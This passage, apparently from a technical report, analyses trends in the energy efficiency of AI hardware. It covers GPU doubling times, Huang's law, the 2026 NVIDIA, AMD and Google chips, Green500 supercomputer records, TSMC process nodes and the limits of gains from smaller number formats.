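| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | FP32 per watt | 1.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | Memory bandwidth per watt | 3.92 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All 102 NVIDIA GPUs | FP16 per watt | 1.6 |
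| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | FP16 per watt with sparsity | 1.39 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 66 GPUs with many FP64 cores | FP64 per watt | 2.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 33 GPUs with few FP64 cores | FP64 per watt | 5.19 |

Tensor cores explain most of the gap between the doubling times of 1.57 and 3.0 years. This can be seen by comparing the 2007 GPU that starts the MIT series with the 2022 H100, keeping their power ratings fixed. On ordinary cores in FP32, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second, which means efficiency doubled every 2.7 years between the two chips. On ordinary cores in FP16, it performs about 130 trillion, and the doubling time falls to 2.3 years. On tensor cores, it performs 989 trillion, and the doubling time is 1.6 years.

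Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of core because they compete for space on the chip. A designer who removes FP64 cores can use the room for tensor cores, and a series that follows only one kind doesn't show this trade-off. Epoch AI tracks them separately and finds that FP16 speed, not adjusted for power, grew by 36% a year, against 62% in the MIT study. The separation is imperfect, because Epoch AI lists the same number in its ordinary FP16 and tensor-core series for a few recent chips, including NVIDIA's B200.

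Combining them makes sense for measuring how much more AI computing a joule provides than it did in 2007. It is riskier for a forecast, because a line fitted through the whole period spreads the sudden gain from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017 evenly over 18 years. The P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017 are both rated at 300 watts, yet FP16 performance rose from 21 trillion operations a second to about 120 trillion. Over the five years from the V100 to the H100, efficiency rose by a factor of 3.5, a doubling time of 2.8 years.

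Some of the remaining differences come from the choice of products. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos give rarely used chips from small vendors the same weight as NVIDIA's bestsellers. Sun and colleagues do the same with gaming cards, and their data end two years after tensor cores appeared. Among NVIDIA's products, restricting the sample to record-holders makes little difference.

The doubling time of 1.57 years appears twice in the table by coincidence. Koomey's machines were complete computers running at full load, and they improved mainly because tubes and then transistors became smaller and took less energy to switch. The GPU series divides one chip's theoretical peak performance by its rated power, and it begins after supply voltages had stopped falling. Much of its growth came from changes in the kind of work, as 16-bit numbers replaced 32-bit ones in 2016 and matrix units replaced general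 ones a year later. Adjusting for the narrower numbers alone, by a factor of two, would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.7 years.

The two series also can't be joined into one continuous trend, because their rates differ during the years they overlap. AMD's processors improved at the 2.6-year rate between 2008 and 2016, when the GPU series had already begun.

### Huang's law

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a much faster trend in the peak AI performance of successive NVIDIA designs. The press named this trend Huang's law. The version Huang showed at a trade fair in 2024 starts with the P100, at 19 trillion operations a second in 2016, and ends with the B200, at 20,000 trillion in 2024. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

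The first figure is for FP16 and the last is for FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law is based on only five chips and uses the smallest format each one supports. They say mixing formats is questionable for describing past progress and "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress, because the number of bits can't keep shrinking. Four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one.

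Huang's law also describes speed and leaves out power. In FP16 without sparsity, the B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second, which reduces the thousandfold gain to 118-fold. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the P100 at 300 watts and the B200 at 1,200, while the MIT data imply 1,000 for the B200. Dividing by the growth in power leaves a 30- to 36-fold gain in performance per watt, a doubling about every 1.6 years. Measured this way, Huang's chips match the FP16 trend, including the jump from tensor cores.

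Huang's version has some merit. A customer whose model gives equally good answers in FP4 does get more useful work from each joule, regardless of how much energy an FP16 operation would have used. But that benefit depends on the model, and past gains from narrower formats are no reason to expect more.

### The chips of 2026

NVIDIA, AMD and Google announced new AI chips in 2026. The table lists NVIDIA's and AMD's own figures for memory bandwidth and for peak performance without sparsity.

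| | NVIDIA Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (trillion operations per second) | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 20,100 |
| FP4 | 35,000 | 40,300 |
| FP64 | 33 | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 19.2 | 23.3 |

Neither NVIDIA nor AMD lists the power of a single chip in these specifications, so estimates of performance per watt depend on outside reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports an unofficial claim that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, partly to stay ahead of AMD. MUFG also lists 2.3 kilowatts. The figure could be out of date, because the Tom's Hardware article also gave a memory bandwidth of 22.2 terabytes a second, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2.

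#### Rubin against the trend

At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin performs 1.7 trillion FP16 operations per joule, 23% more than the H100's 1.4 trillion four years earlier. Doubling every 1.57 years, as in the earlier trend, would have given a nearly sixfold gain. Even at Rubin's original 1.8 kilowatts, the gain would be only 57%. FP16 performance grew fourfold, but rated power grew by a factor of 3.3. That is about 35% a year, far above the 8.6% annual growth in power that the MIT study fitted to 2007 to 2025.

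Efficiency improves faster when measured in FP8. Halving the number of bits usually doubles performance, so Del Sozzo and colleagues leave FP8 and FP4 out of their analysis and use the FP16 trend to represent them. By that rule, the H100 performs about 2.8 trillion FP8 operations per joule. Rubin performs 7.6 trillion, which implies a doubling time of 2.8 years.

The rule no longer holds for the newest chips. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and the MI455X is four times as fast. Both companies now design mainly for FP8 and smaller formats, and FP16 is losing priority, as FP64 did before it. An FP16 series that continues past 2025 will therefore understate the gains for models that run in the smaller formats.

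FP64 has fallen further behind. Rubin has half the H100's FP64 performance and uses more than three times the power, so its FP64 operations per joule are about 85% lower. NVIDIA's alternative is emulation, in which software combines several lower-precision operations to produce a 64-bit result. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists Rubin's emulated FP64 matrix multiplication at 200 trillion operations a second. At that rate, Rubin would roughly match the H100's FP64 efficiency, but only for matrix multiplication.

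AMD's MI455X has very little FP64 hardware. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* describes a separate chip for science, the MI430X, with 288 trillion FP64 operations a second. AMD plans to ship the MI430X in the first half of 2027.

#### AMD and Google

AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), its peak performance is twice that of the previous model, the MI355X, in most formats and four times as high in FP8 and FP4. The MI355X draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. ServeTheHome estimates that the MI455X draws more than 2 kilowatts, based on a full rack's consumption of at least 245 kilowatts. At exactly 2 kilowatts, peak performance per watt would have improved in one generation by a factor of 1.4 in FP16 and 2.8 in FP8. Any higher power would reduce both gains.

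Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.9. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare case of bandwidth growing faster than computing performance, which is true in FP16. But in FP8 and FP4, the formats AMD designed the chip around, performance still grew faster than bandwidth.

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. Google says they have twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, the seventh generation, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Google credits its liquid cooling for part of that gain, so the figure may cover more than the chip. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* claims that Trillium, an earlier generation, has 67% better energy efficiency than the TPU v5e and a 4.7-fold increase in peak performance.

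The doubling in performance per watt may also involve a change in number format. Corsummit, a minor technology site, gives the 8t's peak speed as 12.6 quadrillion operations a second using 4-bit numbers. A full cluster of 9,600 chips would therefore have 2.8 times the total speed Google lists for an Ironwood cluster, close to the "nearly 3x" that Google advertises. If Ironwood's total is for numbers with more bits, some of the nearly threefold gain in speed comes from lower precision, and perhaps some of the doubling per watt does too. Google later added two more versions, the 8tx and the 8i Max, but in November 2026 it still listed all four as coming soon, so outsiders could not yet test these claims.

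#### From chips to sites

NVIDIA now prefers to quote efficiency for a whole data center. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company presented Rubin's headline performance for a 100-megawatt site instead of a single GPU. NVIDIA says such a site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would perform 1.6 trillion FP16 operations per joule.

That is better than the figure for a single rack. A rack holds 72 GPUs and has a maximum rating of 227 kilowatts in NVIDIA's documentation, which gives 1.3 trillion operations per joule. At that rating, 40,000 GPUs would need 126 megawatts before cooling. The 100-megawatt figure for the site assumes that software shifts power between racks, which is possible because in practice most racks draw less than their maximum. This is a sensible way to run a data center, but the site would not reach its peak performance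 while drawing only 100 megawatts.

NVIDIA also advertises that its Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its previous rack, which used B200 chips. By the ratings, Rubin performs only about 1.8 times as many FP4 operations per joule as the B200. The rest of the tenfold gain must come from memory, networking, sparsity, software and the choice of test. NVIDIA made the comparison on one language model with long prompts, and says the performance is subject to change.

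## Measurements of whole computers doing real work

The most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 list performed 4.5 billion FP64 (64-bit floating-point) operations per joule in November 2013 and 65.4 billion ten years later. By June 2026 the record had risen only to 73.3 billion. The list gives these figures in GFLOPS per watt, which is equivalent to billions of operations per joule.

### The Green500 record

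| Period | Leaders | Billion operations per joule | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2013 – Nov 2023 | TSUBAME-KFC to Henri | 4.5 to 65.4 | 2.6 years |
| Nov 2023 – June 2026 | Henri to KAIROS | 65.4 to 73.3 | about 16 years |

At the earlier rate, the record would have reached about 130 billion by June 2026. The favorable measurement interval that TSUBAME-KFC's operators chose in 2013 does not explain the slowdown. Correcting for it lowers the starting point to 4.0 billion and shortens the first doubling time only to 2.5 years.

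Most of the small gain since 2023 came in a single step. JEDI, a German machine, led in November 2024 with 72.7 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2024). A year later, TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) listed KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, first with 73.28 billion, followed by two machines of identical design. Some of the gain over Henri may come from tuning. KAIROS's listed speed of 3.05 petaflops (3.05 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) and listed power of 46 kilowatts give only 66 billion operations per joule, so the higher figure probably comes from the separate, efficiency-tuned run that the rules allow.

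The record has stalled because the chips have stopped improving. JEDI and KAIROS both use NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a general-purpose processor to a GPU of the same generation as the H100, and Henri used the H100 itself. NVIDIA's FP64 performance has declined since that generation, so a newer NVIDIA GPU would not help a site climb the Green500. AMD's forthcoming MI430X might help. The H100's ratings work out to about 96 billion FP64 operations per joule, which the MI430X would beat if it draws less than about 3 kilowatts.

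The record also depends on which machines remain in the TOP500, the ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers, because only those are eligible for the Green500. JEDI had evidently left by November 2025, because a machine with 70.9 billion operations per joule held second place. KAIROS ranked 446th in speed in June 2026. The slowest machine on the November 2025 list ran at 2.857 petaflops, 7.3% more than the slowest in June 2025. Another rise of that size would push KAIROS off the list, and the record could then fall even if no computer had become less efficient.

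Small machines also have an efficiency advantage, though it is easy to overstate. TOP500 (2026) attributes the slightly lower efficiency of ROMEO-2025, the second-placed machine, to its larger size. But the third-placed machine, an extension of the German system Levante, is smaller than ROMEO-2025 and even less efficient.

### The fastest machines

A trend through the fastest machines avoids the bias toward small ones. In a report with Samuel Naffziger of AMD and Zachary Schmidt, which Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, summarizes, the efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. They counted each machine once, in the year it started operating, because the same computer can stay on the TOP500 for years. They began in 2009 because earlier power data were unreliable. (The first Green500 lists had used equipment ratings for some sites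 that missed the deadline for measurements.)

Efficiency doubled at the same rate for the single fastest machine, the fastest tenth and the whole list, although the trend line fitted the larger groups much less closely. The speed of the fastest machine doubled every 2.3 years over the same decade, about as quickly as its efficiency, which implies that its power use stayed roughly constant.

That progress has since stopped, at least for now, among the computers ranked first on the TOP500. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, performs about 52 billion operations per joule. Frontier, which took first place in 2022, performs 53 billion. Doubling every 2.1 years would have brought nearly a fourfold gain over those four years. However, LineShine's efficiency is weak evidence of what the best available chips could do, because US export controls kept its builders from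 buying American GPUs and they used only general-purpose processors of Chinese design.

LineShine allows a clean comparison between a specification sheet and a working computer. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) lists each LX2 processor at 60.3 trillion FP64 operations a second and 690 watts. The machine has 45,360 of these processors. *China's 'LingSheng' Supercomputer Tops TOP500 for First Time in 8 Years* reports that the whole machine draws 42.2 megawatts.

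| Step | Calculation | Billion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed over rated power of one processor | 60,300 ÷ 690 | 87 |
| Linpack reaches 80% of peak speed | × 0.80 | 70 |
| The machine draws 1.35 times the processors' combined rating | ÷ 1.35 | 52 |

So the machine is 40% less efficient than on paper even when it runs Linpack, which is unusually easy on the hardware because it reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Many scientific programs don't, and the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark imitates them by putting more strain on memory and on communication between processors. LineShine also holds first place on HPCG, at 22 petaflops, which is one hundredth of its Linpack speed. If it drew the same power on both, it would perform about 0.5 billion operations per joule on HPCG. It probably draws less power while it waits for data, but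 not a hundred times less, so it would still be less efficient on HPCG than on Linpack.

Simulations may not have gained as much performance per watt as the Green500 record has. A program that behaves like HPCG depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the memory bandwidth per watt of NVIDIA's GPUs has doubled only every 3.9 years.

Precision changes the ranking as well. On a version of Linpack that does much of its arithmetic in smaller number formats, LineShine comes fourth.

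### Fewer new supercomputers

Of the 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500, 27 were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new machines a year earlier. At 27 per list and two lists a year, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years, so better chips reach the list slowly. The fastest new machine, HANGANG in South Korea, also uses the GH200.

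The combined speed of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026). At that pace, it would double in about eight years.

AI hardware is growing much faster. The Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the amount of AI computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the installed total equals more than 15 million H100s. Fifteen million actual H100s would have a combined FP64 peak of about 1,000 exaflops, some 50 times the Linpack total of the TOP500. The TOP500's organizers say growth has moved to large AI data centers, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*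 (Shilov, 2026) also links the record low to AI data centers absorbing new hardware.

A low count doesn't prove that AI companies are outbidding laboratories, though. Entering the list is voluntary, and The Next Platform notes that it by no means covers the whole market for high-performance computing. New capacity on the list also varies with replacement cycles. The November 2024 list added nearly three times as much capacity as the November 2025 list because American national laboratories were replacing their largest machines. The count does show that the best-metered public record of computing efficiency now misses most new computers.

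### AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, mainly from company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models. They estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They fitted trend lines to 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started up.

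| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed (FP16) | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed of each chip | 1.6 times |
| Power needed | 2.0 times |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times |

The performance per watt of AI supercomputers grew 1.34 times a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Nearly all of the gain came from more efficient chips rather than from better cooling or power delivery. The growth rate is close to the one Koomey found for scientific supercomputers in the previous decade, about 1.39 times a year. Scientific supercomputers got faster at roughly constant power, but builders of AI supercomputers have been willing to use more power, so efficiency accounts for less than a third of the growth in AI supercomputer performance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

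The 2.4-year doubling time is longer than the 1.57 years in the MIT study of NVIDIA's GPUs, even though both use FP16. One likely reason is that the period starts in 2019, when V100s, which have tensor cores, already made up most of the installed performance. It therefore excludes the one-time jump that tensor cores brought.

Pilz and colleagues calculated these whole-system figures rather than metering them. They multiplied each chip's advertised peak, without sparsity, by the number of chips, and divided by the power the system needs. In March 2025, Colossus, the supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built, had 200,000 NVIDIA chips, a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations a second and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts. That is 0.67 trillion operations per joule, less than half the 1.41 trillion on the H100's datasheet, because the site needs 1,500 watts for each 700-watt chip.

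The dataset therefore includes the power used by servers, networks and cooling, but assumes that every chip runs at its peak performance. Colossus would perform about 0.35 trillion operations per joule if a training program reached 40% of that peak while the site drew 76% of its maximum power. The 76% is the highest average power draw that Newkirk and colleagues measured in H100 servers. The trend would be unaffected if both percentages stayed the same across generations, but that can't be tested with this dataset.

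Pilz and colleagues extend the trends to project that a leading system in June 2030 would perform 2 × 10²² operations a second and need 9 gigawatts of power. The same system would need 30 gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus. They expect power to be the main constraint even with this gain in efficiency, and suggest that companies may respond by spreading training across several sites.

### AI workloads and deployed services

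Measuring the energy AI programs use as they run avoids the assumption about peak speed, but the results then also depend on everything else that affects performance per watt. Several of the measurements above differ for reasons that have little or nothing to do with better chips. For each difference, the last column shows how many years AI hardware improving at 40% a year would take to achieve the same gain.

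| What changed | Gain in work per joule | Equivalent years of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software tuning on similar hardware (MLPerf Power) | up to 1.28 times | 0.7 |
| Smaller number formats on similar hardware (MLPerf Power) | up to 1.7 times | 1.6 |
| Larger batches when training an image classifier (Latif and colleagues) | 4.1 times | 4.2 |
| Two published measurements of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 6.2 times | 5.4 |

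Two MLPerf Power results a couple of years apart could therefore differ by a factor of two even if the hardware had not improved. The same problem makes it hard to interpret NVIDIA's advertised tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt from its B200 racks to its Rubin racks, since the chips' ratings explain little of that gain.

Progress in chip design is easier to see in specification sheets than in measured results. The sheets don't show how much of a chip's speed a program can use, but they keep software out of the comparison, are available when a chip is released, and exist for old chips that nobody will test again. An operator who wants to know how many answers a megawatt will produce needs the measured results, which include gains from software.

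Google's figures for its Gemini assistant go furthest in that direction. The energy used by the median text request fell 33-fold within a year, to 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. If chips improved by 40% over that year, they would explain a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 24 would have to come from changes in software, utilization and, above all, the models.

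Google's median is the average for a single model, so it could also exaggerate the energy saved when requests shift between models. For example, a service might have a large model that uses 8 watt-hours per request and a small one that uses 0.3. If the large model handles 60% of requests, the reported figure is 8 watt-hours. If its share drops to 40%, the reported figure becomes 0.3, a 27-fold improvement, while the service's total energy use for the same number of requests falls by only 31%.

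## Where the gains came from and which sources are running out

NVIDIA's GPUs became about a thousand times faster at AI inference between 2012 and 2022. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) divides that gain into four factors. Bill Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist, so he knows the designs well but has a reason to credit them over the factories that made the chips.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
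|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats (FP32 to 8 bits) | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing (28 to 5 nanometers) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

The factors multiply to 1,000, and the shares are on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. All of them describe the speed of one chip, and Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, calls the total a gain in "single GPU performance". Power also rose over the same period. On Dally's chart, speed rose 189-fold between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, while rated power rose from 300 to 700 watts. Speed per watt therefore rose 81-fold, or 40-fold without sparsity.

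### Checking the four factors

Estimates of the energy used by single operations support the factor for number formats. Dally reprints Mark Horowitz's figures for 45-nanometer chips. They put the energy for multiplying two FP32 numbers and adding the result to a sum at 4.6 picojoules. The same operation with 8-bit integers and a 32-bit sum takes 0.3 picojoules, about a fifteenth as much. The H100's speeds suggest a smaller factor, since its tensor cores are only four times as fast in 8 bits as in TF32, a 19-bit format that NVIDIA offers as a substitute for FP32. The true factor for the whole chip is probably between 4 and 16, and some of the gain Dally attributes to formats may have come from the tensor cores.

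Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it needs. An instruction for one FP16 multiplication and addition then uses 1.5 picojoules on arithmetic, so 95% of the energy is overhead. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules on arithmetic. If it performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, as in the first tensor cores, the energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

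Little more can be gained by cutting overhead. By the same figures, it now accounts for 30 of the instruction's 140 picojoules, so eliminating it completely would raise efficiency by only 27%.

Sparsity doubles the H100's listed speed from 2,000 trillion to 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but adds less in the newest format, FP4. NVIDIA lists a board of eight B300 GPUs at 108 quadrillion FP4 operations a second without sparsity and 144 quadrillion with it, a gain of a third.

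The four factors account for the entire performance gain without including the increase in power, even though a chip that draws more power can do more work at the same efficiency. Together, they therefore overstate the gain in efficiency, probably because memory and wiring improved less than the arithmetic units did.

Dally now describes a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years and adds packages with several dies (separate pieces of silicon) to the list of causes, according to a summary of a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Putting two dies in one package can double its speed but also roughly doubles its power, so it contributes little to performance per watt.

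### Manufacturing

Of the four sources, only manufacturing has kept delivering the same kind of gains for decades. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's GPUs, states how much less power a circuit needs on each new node when running at the same speed. N7 is TSMC's name for its 7-nanometer process, and A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometers, but these names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.

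| Node | Compared with | Reduction in power | Operations per joule | Logic density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 55% | × 2.2 | × 3.0 | 2018 |
| N5 | N7 | 30% | × 1.4 | × 1.8 | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | 34% | × 1.5 | × 1.6 | 2023 |
| N2P | N3E | 36% | × 1.6 | × 1.2 | after N2 (2025) |
| A16 | N2P | 15–20% | × 1.2–1.25 | up to × 1.1 | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8–10% | × 1.1 | × 1.02–1.03 | 2028 |
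| A14 | N2 | 25–30% | × 1.3–1.4 | × 1.2 | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | not given | not given | × 1.06 | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | not given | not given | not given | 2029 |

The N3E figure comes from *TSMC's 3nm update* (Tom's Hardware), while TSMC's own figure is "over 30%". The production years for the later nodes come from *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* (AnandTech) gives a 60% reduction for N7.

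From N16 to N5, TSMC's power reductions multiply to a factor of 3.2. Dally credits manufacturing with a factor of only 2.5, even though his period also includes the earlier step from 28 to 16 nanometers. Designers can use a new node to save power or to run faster, but they can't get the full benefit of both, and NVIDIA used some of it for speed. TSMC's figures also describe logic circuits, which are only part of a GPU.

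The reductions stated in the table multiply to a factor of 2.8 to 3.0 from N5 in 2020 to A16 in 2027. That is a doubling about every 4.6 years, and the table does not show that manufacturing gains are about to end. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2, which would maintain the pace until 2029. That pace is about a third of what is needed to double efficiency every 1.57 years, as NVIDIA's top GPUs did in FP16 from 2007 to 2025, so design would have to supply the other two-thirds.

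The schedule may also slip. TSMC still says its A16 process will be ready in 2026, as planned, but it now expects volume production in 2027, when customers want it. TSMC (2026) presented A13 mainly as a way to save 6% of a chip's area and promised better power efficiency without giving a number.

Density gains have slowed much more clearly than power savings. N7 tripled the number of logic gates in a given area, while N2P and A14 each add about 20%. This matters for efficiency because one way to save energy is to run more units at a lower voltage and clock speed, and the extra units take up space.

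### The accelerator wall

Tensor cores are one form of specialized hardware. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked in 2019 how much specialized chips owed to good design and how much to better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs to model how much a chip should improve with its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the modeled gain:

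specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

A return that stays at 1 means that designers did no better than keep up with the transistors.

The speed per unit of area of Bitcoin-mining chips rose 510-fold in less than four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 from design. The large gain from design had come earlier, when miners moved from general-purpose processors to custom chips. Later custom chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the processor that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline, but only about 600 times as fast as the first custom chips.

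| Application | Past gain in efficiency | Specialization return | Projected further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-decoding chips | 34 times | below 1 for the best chips | 1.2–14 times |
| Games on GPUs | 4.7–7.5 times | 1.0–1.5 | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 7–14 times | up to 6 | 2.7–3.5 times |

Neural networks for image recognition had the highest return because engineers had only recently begun to design for them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected that return to level off too as the field matured. They argued that a fixed computation can be arranged in hardware in only so many ways. Once designers have found a good arrangement, their main remaining option is to add parallel units, which takes more transistors. They used the term "accelerator wall" for the point at which both transistors and designs stop improving.

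Their projections wrongly assumed that 5 nanometers would be the last node. The later N3E and N2P nodes together improve efficiency by another factor of 2.4 at the same speed, according to TSMC. The projected limits were therefore too low, but the finding that specialized chips depend on better transistors does not rely on that assumption.

NVIDIA's GPUs, which the study did not cover, provide a rough test of that finding. The table shows their gain in FP16 operations per joule divided by the gain TSMC states for the change of process node.

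| Step | Total gain | Gain from manufacturing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | 6 | about 1 | about 6 |
| V100 to H100 (2017–2022) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| H100 to B300 (2022–2025) | 1.45 | about 1 | about 1.4 |

Design alone improved efficiency sixfold in a year when tensor cores arrived, then by about 10% over the next five years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern in Bitcoin chips, where a new kind of hardware brought one large gain and later gains mostly followed improvements in transistors. This test understates the contribution of NVIDIA's designers because they used part of the manufacturing gain for speed, which makes the remainder credited to design look smaller, and put much of their effort into formats smaller than FP16.

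In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) identified chip area as the next major constraint. They modeled the eight nodes from 3 nanometers down to A1.8, well beyond TSMC's published roadmap. In their model, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to manufacture for performance to keep improving at the past rate. One of their proposals is to make accelerators slightly less specialized, so that several tasks can share the same reconfigurable circuits.

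### Number formats

The table compares two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the B300, in FP16 and in each chip's smallest number format. NVIDIA released the B300 about 2.9 years after the H100. The figures exclude sparsity.

| | H100 | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| FP16 (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Smallest format (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 (FP8) | 13,500 (FP4) | 6.8 |
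| FP16 per joule (trillion operations) | 1.41 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Smallest format per joule (trillion operations) | 2.8 | 12.3 | 4.3 |

Efficiency in FP16 rose 1.45-fold, a doubling time of 5.4 years. When each chip uses its smallest format, the gain is 4.3-fold, a doubling time of 1.4 years. The additional factor of 3 comes from the B300 being three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

The FP16 gain is small partly because the H100 and B300 use almost the same manufacturing process. Dally lists the H100 under 5 nanometers, and the B300 uses TSMC's 4NP process, according to NVIDIA. TSMC's 4-nanometer processes are refinements of its 5-nanometer one.

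NVIDIA sells the B300 in two versions, so its specifications are easy to misread. The 1,100-watt rating comes from Supermicro (2025), which builds servers around the slower version. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 1,200 watts for the same speed, which would lengthen the FP16 doubling time to 7.1 years. The faster version, used in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, draws up to 1,400 watts and performs 2,500 trillion FP16 operations a second, for a doubling time of 8.6 years. Epoch AI lists the faster speed under the name B300. Dividing that speed by the slower version's 1,100 watts would give a doubling time of 4.2 years, which is too short.

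Sparsity causes further confusion. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 16-bit speeds of 2.25 quadrillion operations a second for the B200 and 5 quadrillion for the B300. Only the B300 figure includes sparsity, so most of the apparent gain is not real. NVIDIA lists the same 16-bit speed for eight-GPU boards of both chips.

Whole servers improved faster than the chips did. Dally lists NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server at 11.3 kilowatts, and NVIDIA lists the B300 server at about 14 kilowatts. By these ratings, FP16 operations per joule rose by a factor of 1.8, which is a doubling every 3.3 years. With the manufacturer's lower rating of 10.2 kilowatts for an H100 server, the doubling time is 4.0 years. Either way, the power that NVIDIA allows for the rest of the server grew much less than the power of the GPUs.

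#### Why the gain happens only once

Each bit removed from a number halves how many values it can represent. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so most values in a model must be rounded to fit in four bits. Dally compares three ways of using four bits for positive numbers. The largest rounding error is 33% with evenly spaced integers, 13% with a floating-point format, and 9% with a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before.

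Engineers can limit the error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Dally describes a method that uses groups of 16 to 64 numbers. An 8-bit scale factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit of storage to each, so a "4-bit" format uses 4.5 bits per number.

Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves only two more halvings, to 2 bits and then to 1. Even if models still worked at one bit and each halving doubled efficiency, the remaining gain would be a factor of four, or about three years of progress at the 1.57-year doubling time.

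Moving hardware from large number formats to small ones is another source of gains that runs out once little large-format hardware is left to convert. NVIDIA cut the B300's 8-bit integer performance to less than a tenth of the H100's, even though Dally's chart measured performance in that format. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin, the next generation, is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP4 and FP8 but only 1.6 times as fast in FP16.

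Rubin also moved to a 3-nanometer process, so it should have gained from better transistors. At its reported 2.3 kilowatts, it performs fewer FP16 operations per joule than the B300. It performs 1.9 times as many in FP8, but only 1.24 times as many in FP4. FP4 is the fairest comparison because both chips were designed around it.

### The energy cost of moving data

The figures above are for arithmetic, but fetching a number often takes far more energy than computing with it. In Dally's estimates, again for 45-nanometer chips, the energy needed to fetch a number grows with the distance it travels and the size of the memory.

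| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two FP32 numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 50 |
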